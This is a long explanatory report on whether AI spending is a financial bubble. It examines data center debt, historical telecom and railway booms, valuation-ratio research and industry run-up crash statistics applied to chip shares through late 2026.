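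The joint venture paid 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds over $5 billion over the life of the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this to protect its credit rating and the high share price that investors give to software companies. The paper also argues that Meta is certain to owe either the rent or the guarantee. This is slightly overstated, since Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus sold for more than the minimum. But Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for computing was weak, and buyers would then be scarce.

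AI lending differs from telecom lending in the 1990s. Telecom companies' share of new American junk bonds, which carry a high risk of default, rose from about 15 percent in 1997 to around half in 2000. Today much of the money goes to companies with strong credit, and until this year the hyperscalers' cash flow reduced their need to borrow. Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, itself a large lender, argues that pension funds and insurers are steadier lenders than banks, because nobody can withdraw their money overnight and a 20-year data center suits an investor with 20-year obligations. His argument works much better for buildings than for chips. Tobias Adrian (2026) of the International Monetary Fund worries that chips may become obsolete before companies have repaid the loans.

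PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) revisits Arun, a critic of data center finance who had feared that too many loans would fall due at once. Six months later, he thought new bond sales had reduced this danger, but he still worried about the mismatch and about reliance on a few companies.

The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data center developers, private lenders and utilities involved in AI finance. That total includes loans to some of the safest borrowers in the world, so it is a poor measure of possible losses. Bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of this financing. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that this can make sell-offs worse "as it is hard to know where risk resides."

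### Unused fiber and busy chips

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in late 2025 that the telecom comparison fails because most of the fiber was "dark," meaning unused, while almost every AI chip is in use. He was right about the fiber, and the evidence on chips is thin but mostly supports him. However, this contrast is weaker evidence against the comparison than it sounds.

Carriers left fiber dark partly on purpose. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so they laid many more strands than they needed and planned to connect the rest as demand grew. Spare fiber lasts for decades, but chips lose value every month, so it makes no sense to buy them and leave them unused. High use of chips is therefore to be expected, short of a disaster.

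A busy chip can also lose money. In the earlier break-even example, a chip that lasts six years must earn $1.79 an hour, but running costs are only $0.38 of that. At a rent of $1.20, owners would keep every chip busy because the rent covers running costs, even though each chip would be a bad investment. Rents could fall almost 80 percent below break-even before usage dropped.

Telecom carriers had the same problem with the fiber they did use. Traffic was doubling every year, but so many carriers were selling the same routes that the price of bandwidth collapsed, and the busy lines, like the unused ones, failed to earn back their cost.

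Rental prices are a better test than use, and the premium that Anthropic pays for short-term computing power supports Huang for now. In 2000, by contrast, wholesale bandwidth prices were already falling fast. But rental prices don't show how much of the rent comes from AI developers' investors instead of their customers.

### What was left

New owners bought the telecom networks for a small fraction of what they had cost. Iridium spent around $6 billion on a satellite phone system that began service in November 1998, and it filed for bankruptcy the following August. According to Caslon, private investors bought it for $25 million, and the company still operates satellites. A Singapore company paid $250 million for control of Global Crossing, which had owed more than $12 billion. Because the new owners had so little to recover, they could sell bandwidth very cheaply, which helped make online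 video and cloud computing affordable. Google, which had no part in laying the fiber, bought unused strands in the 2000s.

Capital Ethiopia's commentary argues that AI will leave nothing comparable, because chips are about half the cost of a data center and are useless after three to five years. That overstates how quickly chips lose their value, since customers still rent Nvidia chips from 2020. The commentary also leaves out buildings and power equipment, which last longer and account for $2.6 billion of the $8.2 billion cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus. If that share holds across the whole projected boom, spending on these longer-lived assets would be more than 1.1 percent of GDP a year, compared with 0.8 percent for all investment in the telecom boom. Later tenants may not want all of these assets, though. Many data centers built before the AI boom need extensive rebuilding to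 handle today's chips, and the new campuses could become outdated in the same way.

Railways had already followed this pattern in the 1840s. Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passengers and factories gained from it for generations. But railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and many lines paid dividends of only a few percent, although promoters had talked of 10 percent.

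In Fortune (2026), the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI spending with the American railroad boom that ended in 1873. Companies had laid about 33,000 miles of track in a few years, often through places where few people lived. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in September 1873 because it could not sell enough of the Northern Pacific Railway's bonds, and its failure set off a panic and a long depression. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875, finished its line to the west coast in 1883 and went bankrupt again in 1893.

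## Do high valuations reliably lead to price falls?

People who bought Cisco shares at 200 times earnings did badly for 25 years, although the company did well. The pattern is looser for whole markets, but when American shares have been expensive relative to earnings, they have usually returned less than normal over the next ten years. Returns can be poor without a crash, however, and a high valuation is almost useless for forecasting returns over the next year.

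### Measuring a whole market

A market's price-earnings ratio is the price of all its shares divided by the companies' combined yearly profit. Profits can collapse in a recession, making cheap shares look expensive. In the spring of 2009 the ratio for the American market passed 100, although share prices had just halved and were starting a long recovery.

Economists therefore often use the CAPE, or cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. The San Francisco Fed's *Stock Market Valuation and the Macroeconomy* defines it as the inflation-adjusted value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, divided by the companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. In March 2009 the CAPE was about 13, below its long-run norm of 16.6, so it measured how expensive stocks were much more accurately than the ordinary ratio did.

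Averaging profits over ten years makes a market look more expensive when its profits have grown quickly. Suppose two markets both sell for 20 times their latest yearly profit. If real profits have grown 2 percent a year in one and 7 percent in the other, their CAPEs are about 22 and 27. The second CAPE is higher only because that market's earlier profits were smaller relative to its latest profit.

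### What high ratios predict

The classic evidence comes from *Stock Prices, Earnings, and Expected Dividends* (Campbell and Shiller, 1988). Using American share prices, dividends and earnings from 1871 to 1987, the paper compared several valuation ratios at the start of each year with the real return, including dividends, over the next one, three and ten years. The figures below are the share of the variation in returns that each ratio explained.

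| Ratio at the start | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's dividends to price | 3.9 percent | 11.0 percent | 26.6 percent |
| Last year's earnings to price | 1.9 percent | 9.0 percent | 29.6 percent |
| Ten-year average earnings to price | 4.0 percent | 11.1 percent | 40.1 percent |
| Thirty-year average earnings to price | 6.7 percent | 19.5 percent | 56.6 percent |

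The ratio in the third row is essentially the inverse of the CAPE. It explains 40 percent of the variation in ten-year returns, which is impressive for a single number, but only 4 percent of the variation in one-year returns, which is close to useless in practice. Yearly returns on American shares typically differ from their average by about 18 percentage points, and a forecaster using this ratio would still typically be off by 17.6. For ten-year returns, the ratio cuts the typical error by about 23 percent.

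This fits Shiller's reply to Fama that excess in prices can take many years to disappear. The small yearly drag on returns adds up, while ordinary ups and downs partly cancel out. Campbell and Shiller argued that if prices swing more than dividends justify, as Shiller claimed, those swings must partly reverse, which makes returns predictable over long periods.

The main weakness is that the ten-year results rest on about ten separate decades. Campbell and Shiller measured a ten-year return from every starting year, but the returns starting in 1920 and 1921 share nine years. They corrected their significance tests for this overlap, which makes the tests fairer but doesn't add independent data.

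### Welch and Goyal's objection

Campbell and Shiller fitted their equations to the whole period and then measured how well the equations described that same period. But an investor in 1950 did not have the data for 1951 to 1987. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, therefore tested whether such ratios would have helped somebody forecasting with only the data available then.

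For each year they fitted the equation using only earlier data, forecast the next return on shares above short-term interest rates, and compared the error with that of a very simple rival, the average of all past returns. Their score is

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the equation) / (average squared error of the past average)

A positive score means that the equation beat the simple average, and a negative score means that it did worse. These are the results for ten-year average earnings relative to price:

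| Forecast | Fit to all data, 1882–2005 | Real-time forecasts from 1902 | Real-time forecasts from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 4.9 percent | +2.1 percent | −11.5 percent |
| Five years ahead | 16.5 percent | −2.9 percent | −25.7 percent |

The ratio worked modestly for one-year forecasts over the whole century but failed badly after 1965. Welch and Goyal tried 90 combinations of dividend and earnings ratios, time periods and horizons. Only 27 fitted the past well enough to be worth testing, and only five of those beat the simple average by a statistically significant margin. An investor would also have had to know in advance which five to use.

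Later evidence is little better. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested the original 17 predictors and 29 newer ones with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer predictors no longer fitted even past data, and half of the rest forecast poorly. A few still did reasonably well.

### Cochrane's reply

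*The Dog That Did Not Bark* (Cochrane, 2007) responds that such tests cannot show that returns are unpredictable. The ratio of prices to dividends rises and falls but does not drift indefinitely, so when it is unusually high, it can come down only if dividends then grow unusually fast or prices grow unusually slowly. In American data from 1927 to 2004, a high ratio did not predict faster dividend growth, which leaves slow price growth, and therefore low returns.

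Cochrane's evidence that returns are predictable is that high valuations have not reliably been followed by faster dividend growth. He simulated markets in which returns were unpredictable, and only 1 to 2 percent of them had dividend growth as unresponsive to valuations as in the real data.

He also simulated markets in which returns were predictable. In 30 to 40 percent of them, real-time forecasts did at least as badly as Welch and Goyal had found, because a few decades of data are too few to estimate the forecasting equation precisely. But he accepted their warning about using these forecasts for aggressive market timing.

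Welch and Goyal answered that if too little data were the whole problem, the forecasts should have started badly and improved as data accumulated. They did the opposite, which is good reason to think the relation itself changed. The most plausible reading of the dispute is that high valuations do lower later returns, but by an amount that nobody can estimate well and around a norm that changes over time.

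### How a high ratio returns to normal

Suppose an index stands at 3,200 and its companies earn 100 a year, so its price-to-earnings ratio is 32, twice a norm of 16. The ratio can return to 16 if the index halves, if earnings double, or through a combination of changes in both.

| Path | Yearly earnings growth | Earnings at the end | Index at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall | None | 100 | 1,600 | −50 percent |
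| Mixture, over ten years | 4 percent | 148 | 2,370 | −26 percent |
| Almost flat, over ten years | 7 percent | 197 | 3,150 | −2 percent |
| Slow rise, over ten years | 10 percent | 259 | 4,150 | +30 percent |

Someone who said at the start that the market was twice as expensive as normal would have been right in all four cases, but only the first would look like a bubble bursting.

If the price-to-earnings ratio halves, shareholders lose about 6.7 percent a year when the decline takes ten years and about 3.4 percent a year when it takes twenty. With earnings growing 5 percent a year and dividends adding 1.5 percent, their total return over the ten-year decline is roughly zero before inflation.

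Something like the third row has happened in the American market. The S&P 500 hardly changed in dollars between late November 1968, when it stood at about 108, and August 1982, when it stood at 102, while the CAPE fell from about 22 to below 7. Consumer prices nearly tripled in those years, so the index lost about two-thirds of its purchasing power. The index also fell by almost half in 1973–74 and then recovered.

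### Has the norm moved?

This assumes that the ratio has a fixed norm to return to. With no growth in earnings, a return from a CAPE of 32 to 16.6 means a 48 percent fall in prices, a return to 20 means a 38 percent fall, and a return to 25 means a 22 percent fall.

*The Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Siegel, 2016) argued that changes in accounting rules have made CAPE-based forecasts too pessimistic. Companies now have to write down assets that lose value but usually cannot write up those that gain, so large losses in recessions drag down the ten-year average of earnings. If so, the same business would have a higher CAPE today than fifty years ago.

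Investors may also simply accept lower returns than they used to, perhaps because cheap index funds have made owning shares easier and less risky. The formula P = D/(r − g) can be rearranged as

r = D/P + g

where D/P is the dividend yield. If prices double relative to dividends and stay there, a 4 percent yield becomes 2 percent, and the return that shareholders can expect drops by two points a year for good. No fall has to follow. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) made this point about a "new normal" for valuations and added that 32 was expensive whether the right norm was 16, 20 or a little higher.

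That warning referred to the autumn of 2017, when the S&P 500 stood at around 2,550. The index briefly fell about 12 percent below that level in the pandemic crash of March 2020, but by the end of October 2025 it had passed 6,800. Earnings had grown strongly and the CAPE had risen further, to about 40. The ten years end in the autumn of 2027, and only a huge fall before then would make the decade a bad one.

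Waiting for the CAPE to return to its old norm has been costly for much longer than that. Since the early 1990s it has spent less than a year in total below 16.6, in late 2008 and the first half of 2009. Even at the lowest point of the 2008–09 crash, the S&P 500 was about 60 percent higher than in early 1992.

### Greenspan's warning in 1996

On December 5, 1996, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. Two days earlier, Campbell and Shiller had told the Fed's board that shares looked overpriced. Greenspan made no forecast, but markets around the world fell the next day, and people have treated the remark as a warning ever since.

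| Date | S&P 500 | Compared with the day of the speech | CAPE, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 1996 | 744 | | 28 |
| March 24, 2000 | 1,527 | +105 percent | 43 |
| October 9, 2002 | 777 | +4 percent | 22 |
| March 9, 2009 | 677 | −9 percent | 13 |

After Greenspan's warning, the market doubled and then lost half its value, but its 2002 low was still slightly above its level when he spoke. It took more than twelve years and a second crash, which started in the housing market, to bring it below that level. Investors who held on throughout had gained about 12 percent by March 2009, counting dividends, though consumer prices had risen by about a third.

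An investor who sold on the day of the speech and bought short-term government debt would have gained about 17 percent by March 2000, while shares gained well over 100 percent. By October 2002 the seller would have been up roughly 29 percent, compared with 13 percent for shares. Few fund managers could have kept their clients through the three years when they trailed the market. The comparison also favors the seller because it ends at the bottom of the market.

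Ten years after the speech, in December 2006, the index was around 1,415. Shareholders had earned nearly 6 percent a year after inflation, a little less than the long-run American average, despite a starting CAPE of 28. Buyers at the March 2000 peak, when the CAPE was 43, lost about 3 percent a year after inflation over their ten years. The more extreme valuation led to a much worse decade, as Campbell and Shiller's results suggest it should, but the 1996 valuation had little effect on returns until 2008.

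### Japan after 1989

In his speech, Greenspan mentioned Japan as an example of the long contractions that could follow. Japan is the strongest case for taking high valuations seriously, but investors who acted on them early did badly for a few years there too. By the end of 1986, Japanese shares cost nearly 50 times earnings, about three times the American ratio. Japan's main index, the Nikkei 225, then doubled in three years.

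| Date | Nikkei 225 | Compared with the end of 1986 | Compared with the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1986 | 18,701 | | |
| December 29, 1989 | 38,916 | +108 percent | |
| August 18, 1992 | 14,309 | −23 percent | −63 percent |
| April 28, 2003 | 7,608 | −59 percent | −80 percent |
| March 10, 2009 | 7,055 | −62 percent | −82 percent |
| February 22, 2024 | 39,099 | +109 percent | Regained |

Japan's sceptics of 1986 were eventually right by a wide margin, whereas those who heeded Greenspan were barely right. Much of the difference is due to the starting ratio of price to earnings. At the 1989 peak, Japanese shares cost around 60 times earnings. The ratio was this high partly because companies owned large stakes in one another and did not count all the profits behind those stakes as their own, but shares were extremely expensive even allowing for that.

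When the index regained its peak in 2024, shares sold for about 16 or 17 times earnings. Getting back to the peak at that ratio required earnings per share to grow about 3.6-fold, or slightly less than 4 percent a year over 34 years. If earnings had grown 7 percent a year, the recovery would have taken about 19 years.

Profits fell along with share prices after 1989, so the price-earnings ratio was a poor guide during the decline. By the mid-1990s the ratio on the Tokyo exchange was higher than at the peak, although the Nikkei had lost about half its value.

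### Where the market stands now

According to 樊's summary, the Federal Reserve judged in its November 2026 report that American share valuations were still high, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. The Fed's main measure is the forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the share price by the earnings analysts expect over the next twelve months. The ratio fell over the past year because expected earnings rose, but it is still above its historical median.

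This is a change from a year earlier, when the Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations* described rising valuations and a forward ratio well above the median. American Banker's *Fed points to market froth as leading stability risk* quoted the Fed's warning that such valuations could make "outsized drops" more likely. Earlier in 2026, the Bank of Canada's *Financial markets* found that the share prices of S&P 500 companies had risen faster than their expected earnings over twelve months, even though analysts expected those earnings to grow 17 percent that year.

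When the forward price-earnings ratio falls because earnings forecasts have risen, the lower ratio is reassuring only to the extent that the forecasts are reliable. Suppose an index rises from 7,000 to 7,700 while expected earnings rise from 280 to 350. The forward ratio drops from 25 to 22. If companies then earn only 280, investors will have paid 27.5 times earnings, up from 25 the year before.

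The way companies account for AI chips is a particular reason for caution about those forecasts. Suppose cloud companies buy $100 billion of chips from a maker with a gross margin of 75 percent, and spread the cost over six years. In the year of the sale, the chip maker's gross profit rises by $75 billion, while the buyers deduct only about $17 billion. If the companies are all in the same index, its combined profit rises by $58 billion before the chips have brought in any revenue from users. If the orders stop the next year, the $75 billion profit disappears, but the buyers still deduct $17 billion. Heavy spending on AI therefore makes the whole market look cheaper relative to current earnings while the spending lasts. The CAPE is less affected because it averages earnings over ten years.

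The Fed also tracks the equity premium, the extra return that investors can expect from shares over safe government bonds. It estimates the premium by taking expected earnings as a percentage of the share price and subtracting the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds. If the forward price-earnings ratio is 22, the earnings yield is about 4.5 percent, and if the real bond yield is 2.5 percent, the premium is about 2 percentage points. The actual premium is near the low end of its historical range. The Bank of Canada had estimated that it was lower only about 5 percent of the time in recent history.

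A thin premium mainly points to disappointing returns compared with bonds, not necessarily to a fall in prices. The premium can also widen without share prices falling, if bond yields drop or profits grow.

A market-wide average can understate how expensive AI shares are, and the Bank of Canada noted that high valuations are increasingly concentrated in a few sectors. Suppose AI companies make up 40 percent of an index's value and sell for 40 times earnings, while the rest sell for 18 times. The whole index then sells for about 23 times earnings, which looks only moderately high. If the AI shares alone fell to 18 times earnings and profits stayed the same, the index would lose 22 percent.

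## How often does a steep price rise end in a crash?

A valuation ratio is a poor guide to the next year or two. The size of an industry's recent price rise is a much better guide to the risk of a crash, but it doesn't help forecast the average return. The main evidence is *Bubbles for Fama*, by Greenwood and colleagues, which took up Fama's challenge to find a systematic way of identifying bubbles. Fama defined a bubble as an irrational price rise that makes a steep fall predictable.

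### Forty American run-ups

The paper sorts American shares from 1926 to 2014 into 48 industries and keeps those with at least ten companies. It weights each company in an industry's return by market value. An industry has a run-up when its shares have returned at least 100 percent over two years, beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over those two years, and returned at least 50 percent over five years. The five-year condition rules out most recoveries from a slump.

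A crash is a fall of at least 40 percent from any point in the two years after the industry first qualifies. Greenwood and colleagues chose a short deadline so that someone who called a bubble in 1996 could not claim credit for a fall in 2000. However, the definition misses slow declines. An industry that lost 20 percent a year for four years would be down 59 percent, but it would not count because it would be down only 36 percent after two years.

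Forty run-ups met the definition, and 21 of them ended in a crash. That is 53 percent, compared with a 14 percent chance of a crash for an American industry in any two-year period. Most of the crashes were sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20 percent in a single month.

The paper repeated the count for smaller and larger run-ups, and for broad sectors in other countries between 1987 and 2012. A "boom" in the table is a return at least 40 percentage points above that of short-term government debt over the two years after the run-up.

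| Size of run-up, at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Boomed again | Run-ups abroad | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 168 | 20 percent | 20 percent | 237 | 36 percent |
| 75 percent | 77 | 36 percent | 14 percent | 153 | 42 percent |
| 100 percent | 40 | 53 percent | 18 percent | 107 | 50 percent |
| 125 percent | 21 | 76 percent | 10 percent | 74 | 53 percent |
| 150 percent | 15 | 80 percent | 13 percent | 51 | 67 percent |

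The crash rate climbs with each larger price rise in the table, while the chance of another boom stays level or falls. The crash rate climbs less steeply abroad, where 24 percent of sectors crash in any two-year period anyway. The highest rate in the table, 80 percent, represents 12 crashes in 15 cases.

### Why the average return is still about zero

A crash was slightly more likely than not, but the 40 industries returned 0 percent on average over the next two years, the same as the market over those periods. Gains in the industries that kept rising almost exactly offset losses in the others.

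| Outcome | Episodes | Average return over two years | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −42 percent | −22 points |
| No crash | 19 | +46 percent | +22 points |
| All run-ups | 40 | 0 percent | |

Fama is right that an investor who moved from the industry into the whole market after each run-up would, on average, have ended up no better off, despite avoiding 21 crashes.

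An investor who sold health care shares when they first qualified as a run-up, in April 1978, would have missed a gain of about 280 percent over the next four years. The shares returned 70 percent in the first two years, qualified again in April 1980, and returned another 124 percent in the two years after that.

A crash also doesn't always mean a loss for people who bought when the industry qualified, because the 40 percent fall is measured from the later peak. Shares in precious metals companies qualified in December 1979, rose another 108 percent in nine months and then fell 48 percent, which left them 9 percent above their December 1979 price. On average, the industries that crashed rose another 30 percent over about six months before they began to fall. Computer hardware, which qualified in March 1999, rose 113 percent over 17 months before losing 68 percent.

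Fama's point is weaker for an investor who can hold cash. In an average two-year period, an American industry beat short-term government debt by 21 percentage points. After a run-up of 100 percent it trailed by 10 points, and after one of 125 percent by 30. A comparison with the market does not show this shortfall because the whole market also did badly after industry run-ups, returning about 0 percent over two years. With so few cases, though, the 10-point shortfall is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

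### Which run-ups crash?

Investors know more about an industry than its price, so the paper compared eleven other features of run-ups that crashed and run-ups that did not. The most useful features are below, with turnover included for comparison.

| Feature when the industry qualified | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | −3 points |
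| Companies that issued at least 5 percent more shares in the past year | 34 percent | 22 percent |
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
| CAPE of the whole market | 25 | 19 |
| Turnover rank | 67 | 70 |

Volatility is how much a share's price moves from day to day, and the paper ranks each share against all others from 0 to 100. Issuance matters because managers who think their shares are overpriced have a reason to sell more of them. Acceleration is the two-year return minus the first-year return. An industry that gained 30 percent in the first year and 150 percent over both years would score 120. Run-ups also crashed more often when the youngest companies in the industry had risen the most.

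In the American data, turnover, the share of a company's stock that changes hands each month, did not distinguish industries that crashed from those that kept rising, because trading was heavy in nearly all the run-ups. The paper's abstract nonetheless lists turnover among the features that help. Sales growth did not help either, because sales were growing quickly in both groups. Strong revenue is therefore unlikely to settle the argument about AI shares.

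Taken one at a time, the useful features explained between 7 and 19 percent of the variation in returns over the next two years. Even at 19 percent, a forecaster's typical error shrinks by only about a tenth. The link with stock issuance was large, however. When the share of companies issuing stock was 10 percentage points higher, the industry's return over the next two years was about 11 points lower.

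Among eleven features, one or two might look useful by luck. After a correction for this, six still distinguished crashes from other run-ups in the American data, and eight did in the international data. But none of the eleven reliably forecast an American industry's return relative to the market. They mostly forecast the industry and the market falling together, which is why Greenwood and colleagues say that an investor who spots a bubble should get out of shares altogether.

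In a 2017 draft, Greenwood and colleagues said that strategies using these features beat holding all industries by at least 10 percentage points over two years or more. But in the published version, they warned that such strategies depend on knowing in advance which features will matter. They also said that beating the market over a single year was virtually impossible, because even a correct prediction of a crash came about six months before the peak.

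### Whole markets that doubled

Crashes are much rarer when the boom covers a country's whole stock market. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) uses yearly returns for 41 national markets, some of them from 1900, to examine what happened after a market doubled. It includes markets that closed because of war or revolution and counts them as near-total losses, so the sample is not limited to markets that survived.

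| | Cases | Halved within a year | Doubled within a year | Half or less after five years | Double or more after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market doubled in one year | 72 | 4 percent | 8 percent | 15 percent | 26 percent |
| Market doubled in three years | 460 | 5 percent | 4 percent | 10 percent | 22 percent |
| Any starting year | | 2 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent | 26 percent |

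A boom roughly doubled the risk that a market would lose half its value, but the risk was still small. The market was about twice as likely to double again over five years as to lose half its value. Goetzmann concludes that investors and regulators pay too much attention to a few famous crashes. One of his early examples is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank whose shares doubled in 1602 and did not fall back to their old level until 1683.

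Goetzmann's test for a crash is stricter than the one for industries. It requires a fall of 50 percent instead of 40, and it checks the market only once, exactly five years later, so a market that collapsed and recovered by then does not count. Goetzmann also lists the year-end levels of the 72 markets that doubled in a single year. Eighteen of them, or 25 percent, stood at half their boom level or lower at one or more of the next five year-ends, compared with 15 percent at the five-year mark alone. Much of the remaining difference from the industry results is due to diversification, since a national market rarely depends on one technology.

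Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, returned to industry data and explained the higher crash rate after booms differently. They argue that a boom is mainly a sign that an industry is volatile, and that volatile industries are more likely than others both to crash and to boom again. If so, a run-up predicts large price moves but not their direction.

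Greenwood and colleagues had anticipated this. They compared industries with the same past volatility and found that those with a run-up were still far more likely to crash. The newer paper also uses a different test, measuring returns in the twelve months after an industry doubled within a year. In its data for 1926 to 2024, returns after a boom were clearly lower than usual, but subtracting the market's return removed the difference. That agrees with the earlier paper's finding that industry booms tend to come late in a general rally. The lower returns matter for somebody choosing between chip shares and cash, while the comparison with the market matters for somebody choosing between chip shares and an index fund.

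### How much can forty episodes prove?

Many of the 40 run-ups came from the same boom. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities, for example, all qualified in 1928 or 1929. If run-ups that began less than two years apart count as one period, there are only 14 periods. In six of them every industry on the list crashed, in six none did, and two were mixed. The crash rate is still about half, but the margin of error around 53 percent widens from about 37 to 68 percent with 40 independent cases to about 27 to 79 percent with 14.

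The dot-com years affect the result only modestly. Five of the run-ups qualified in 1999 or 2000, and all five crashed. Of the other 35, 16 crashed, or 46 percent, which is still more than three times the usual rate.

The thresholds are harder to defend. Greenwood and colleagues admit that the two-year window and the 100 percent cutoff are somewhat arbitrary, and small changes to them would move some industries between the crash and survivor groups. Restaurants and hotels qualified in November 1967 and count as a survivor because they fell at most 29 percent over the next two years. Personal services qualified six months later in the same rally and count as a crash because they fell 69 percent.

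Their best answer is that the crash rate rises steadily with the size of the run-up, which a lucky choice of cutoff would not produce. They also report similar results with other definitions of a run-up. The international data are weaker evidence because 88 percent of the observations date from 1996 or later and many countries shared the dot-com and commodity booms. Goetzmann and colleagues ran a better test on American industry records from 1871 to 1938, most of which predate the original data. They found 52 booms under nearly the same definition, and average prices afterward were again roughly flat.

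### AI chip shares from 2023 to 2026

The usual benchmark for chip shares is the PHLX Semiconductor index of 30 US-listed companies. The 2025 and October 2026 levels below come from two EconoTimes articles, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) and *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

| Date | PHLX chip index | Change since the previous row |
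|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | About 2,530 | |
| End of 2023 | About 4,175 | +65 percent |
| End of 2024 | About 4,980 | +19 percent |
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | +42 percent |
| October 6, 2026 | 13,218 | +87 percent |

The PHLX semiconductor index gained 97 percent in the two years to the end of 2024, while the S&P 500 gained 53 percent, so the index did not yet qualify as a run-up. But the index caps the weight of its largest members, and Greenwood and colleagues do not. Nvidia and Broadcom together gained about $3.8 trillion in market value over those two years, and the whole American chip industry had been worth less than $2 trillion at the start. Without caps, chip shares must have roughly tripled, so they qualified as a run-up by the end of 2024 at the latest.

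Anyone who sold then, because a crash was more likely than not, missed a further rise of 165 percent by October 2026. The PHLX index fell about 40 percent between July 2024 and April 2025 at daily closing prices, but much less at month-end prices, which the paper uses to measure returns. So the first AI run-up, like health care in 1978, probably counts as one that did not crash within two years.

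Chip shares then qualified as a run-up a second time, even on the capped index, which by early October 2026 had risen roughly 150 percent over two years, well over 100 points more than the S&P 500. Run-ups of that size have been followed by a crash within two years 53 percent of the time. The other features can suggest whether this one is more or less dangerous than average.

In January 2026 Robin Greenwood applied his own list of features to AI shares for Planet Money, a public radio program. *Are we in an AI bubble?* (Guo, 2026) reported his verdict as "early bubble." Valuations were high but below those of the dot-com peak, and volatility had risen in parts of the market. The missing feature was acceleration, since prices were rising but not speeding up.

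That changed within months. StockCharts' *Is This an AI Bubble?* reported in mid-2026 that shares in the memory chip maker Micron had risen more than 230 percent in three months, and Intel's more than 192 percent. From the end of 2024 to October 6, 2026, the PHLX index gained 165 percent, of which 42 points came in the first year. Its acceleration was therefore about 123 points, the average for run-ups that crashed, and it reached that level in 21 months instead of 24.

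Individual share prices also began to move further apart. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports calculations by Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, of how widely monthly returns differ between shares around the world. The figure for May 2026 was 15.6 percent, about twice the average since 1995, and only December 1999 and February 2000 were higher. This differs from the paper's measure of volatility, but the two usually rise together.

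Share issuance is the most ambiguous feature. Lamont said in February that there was no bubble yet, partly because companies were buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares, which would be odd if their managers thought the shares were overpriced. By late May, Goldman Sachs forecast a record $225 billion of new share offerings for 2026, with SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI expected to supply much of it. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic had raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever.

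Even so, the forecast offerings came to less than a quarter of the buybacks. The paper also counts how many companies within the industry issue shares, and none of those three companies is mainly a chip maker. The record offerings are better evidence of enthusiasm for AI in general than of enthusiasm for chip shares.

In the autumn of 2025 the market's CAPE was about 40, far above the average of 25 for run-ups that crashed. According to Lamont, analysts expected the long-term earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow 20.2 percent a year, compared with 18.6 percent at the peak in 2000. Since 1985 their forecasts have averaged 13 percent, while actual growth has been about 7 percent. A study of individual shares by Christian Stolborg and Greenwood, summarized in Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), found that crash risk was highest where analysts were most bullish.

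Most of the features therefore suggest that the odds of a crash are somewhat above 53 percent. They cannot support a precise figure, because each explains little on its own and they tend to appear together. The payoff table is also relevant to investors. It shows that the average return after run-ups of this size was about zero, and that the industries that did not crash gained 46 percent.

*Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) reported the declines since October, which by the end of November had cut the chip index by about a quarter. Of the 40 run-ups studied by Greenwood and colleagues, 29 were followed by a similar fall, of at least 25 percent. In 21 of those 29 cases the loss went on to reach 40 percent or more, a crash rate of 72 percent, though the same caution about counting one boom several times applies.

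The index dropped another 6.4 percent on December 4, a day after closing above 10,000 (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It would have to fall about 15 percent more to be 40 percent below its October 6 level.

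## Can statistical tests detect a bubble while it is still growing?

Greenwood and colleagues judged booms by how far prices had risen. Other research looks at the shape of the rise, especially whether it is speeding up. These tests need little more than a price series, so anyone can run them every month. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas routinely applies one to house prices around the world. The tests can detect acceleration as it happens, but the share price of a fairly valued technology company can accelerate too, and researchers who ran nearly the same test on the same Nasdaq index have reached opposite conclusions.

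### Why a bubble should speed up

Suppose a share is worth $100 and trades at $110, and every buyer knows it. The extra $10 will never pay a dividend, so buyers will pay for it only if they expect to resell it for more. Let r be the yearly return they require, and let q be the chance that the bubble bursts during the year and the extra value disappears. If the bubble survives the year, it must have grown by a factor x that is large enough to make up for the risk of losing everything:

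(1 − q) · x = 1 + r

x = (1 + r) / (1 − q)

If r is 8 percent and q is 20 percent, then x = 1.08 / 0.80 = 1.35, so the extra $10 must grow 35 percent a year for as long as the bubble lasts. Economists call this a rational bubble because its holders know they are overpaying and still earn 8 percent a year on average.

| Chance of bursting each year | Average life of the bubble | Yearly growth while it lasts |
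|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 8 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 years | 20 percent |
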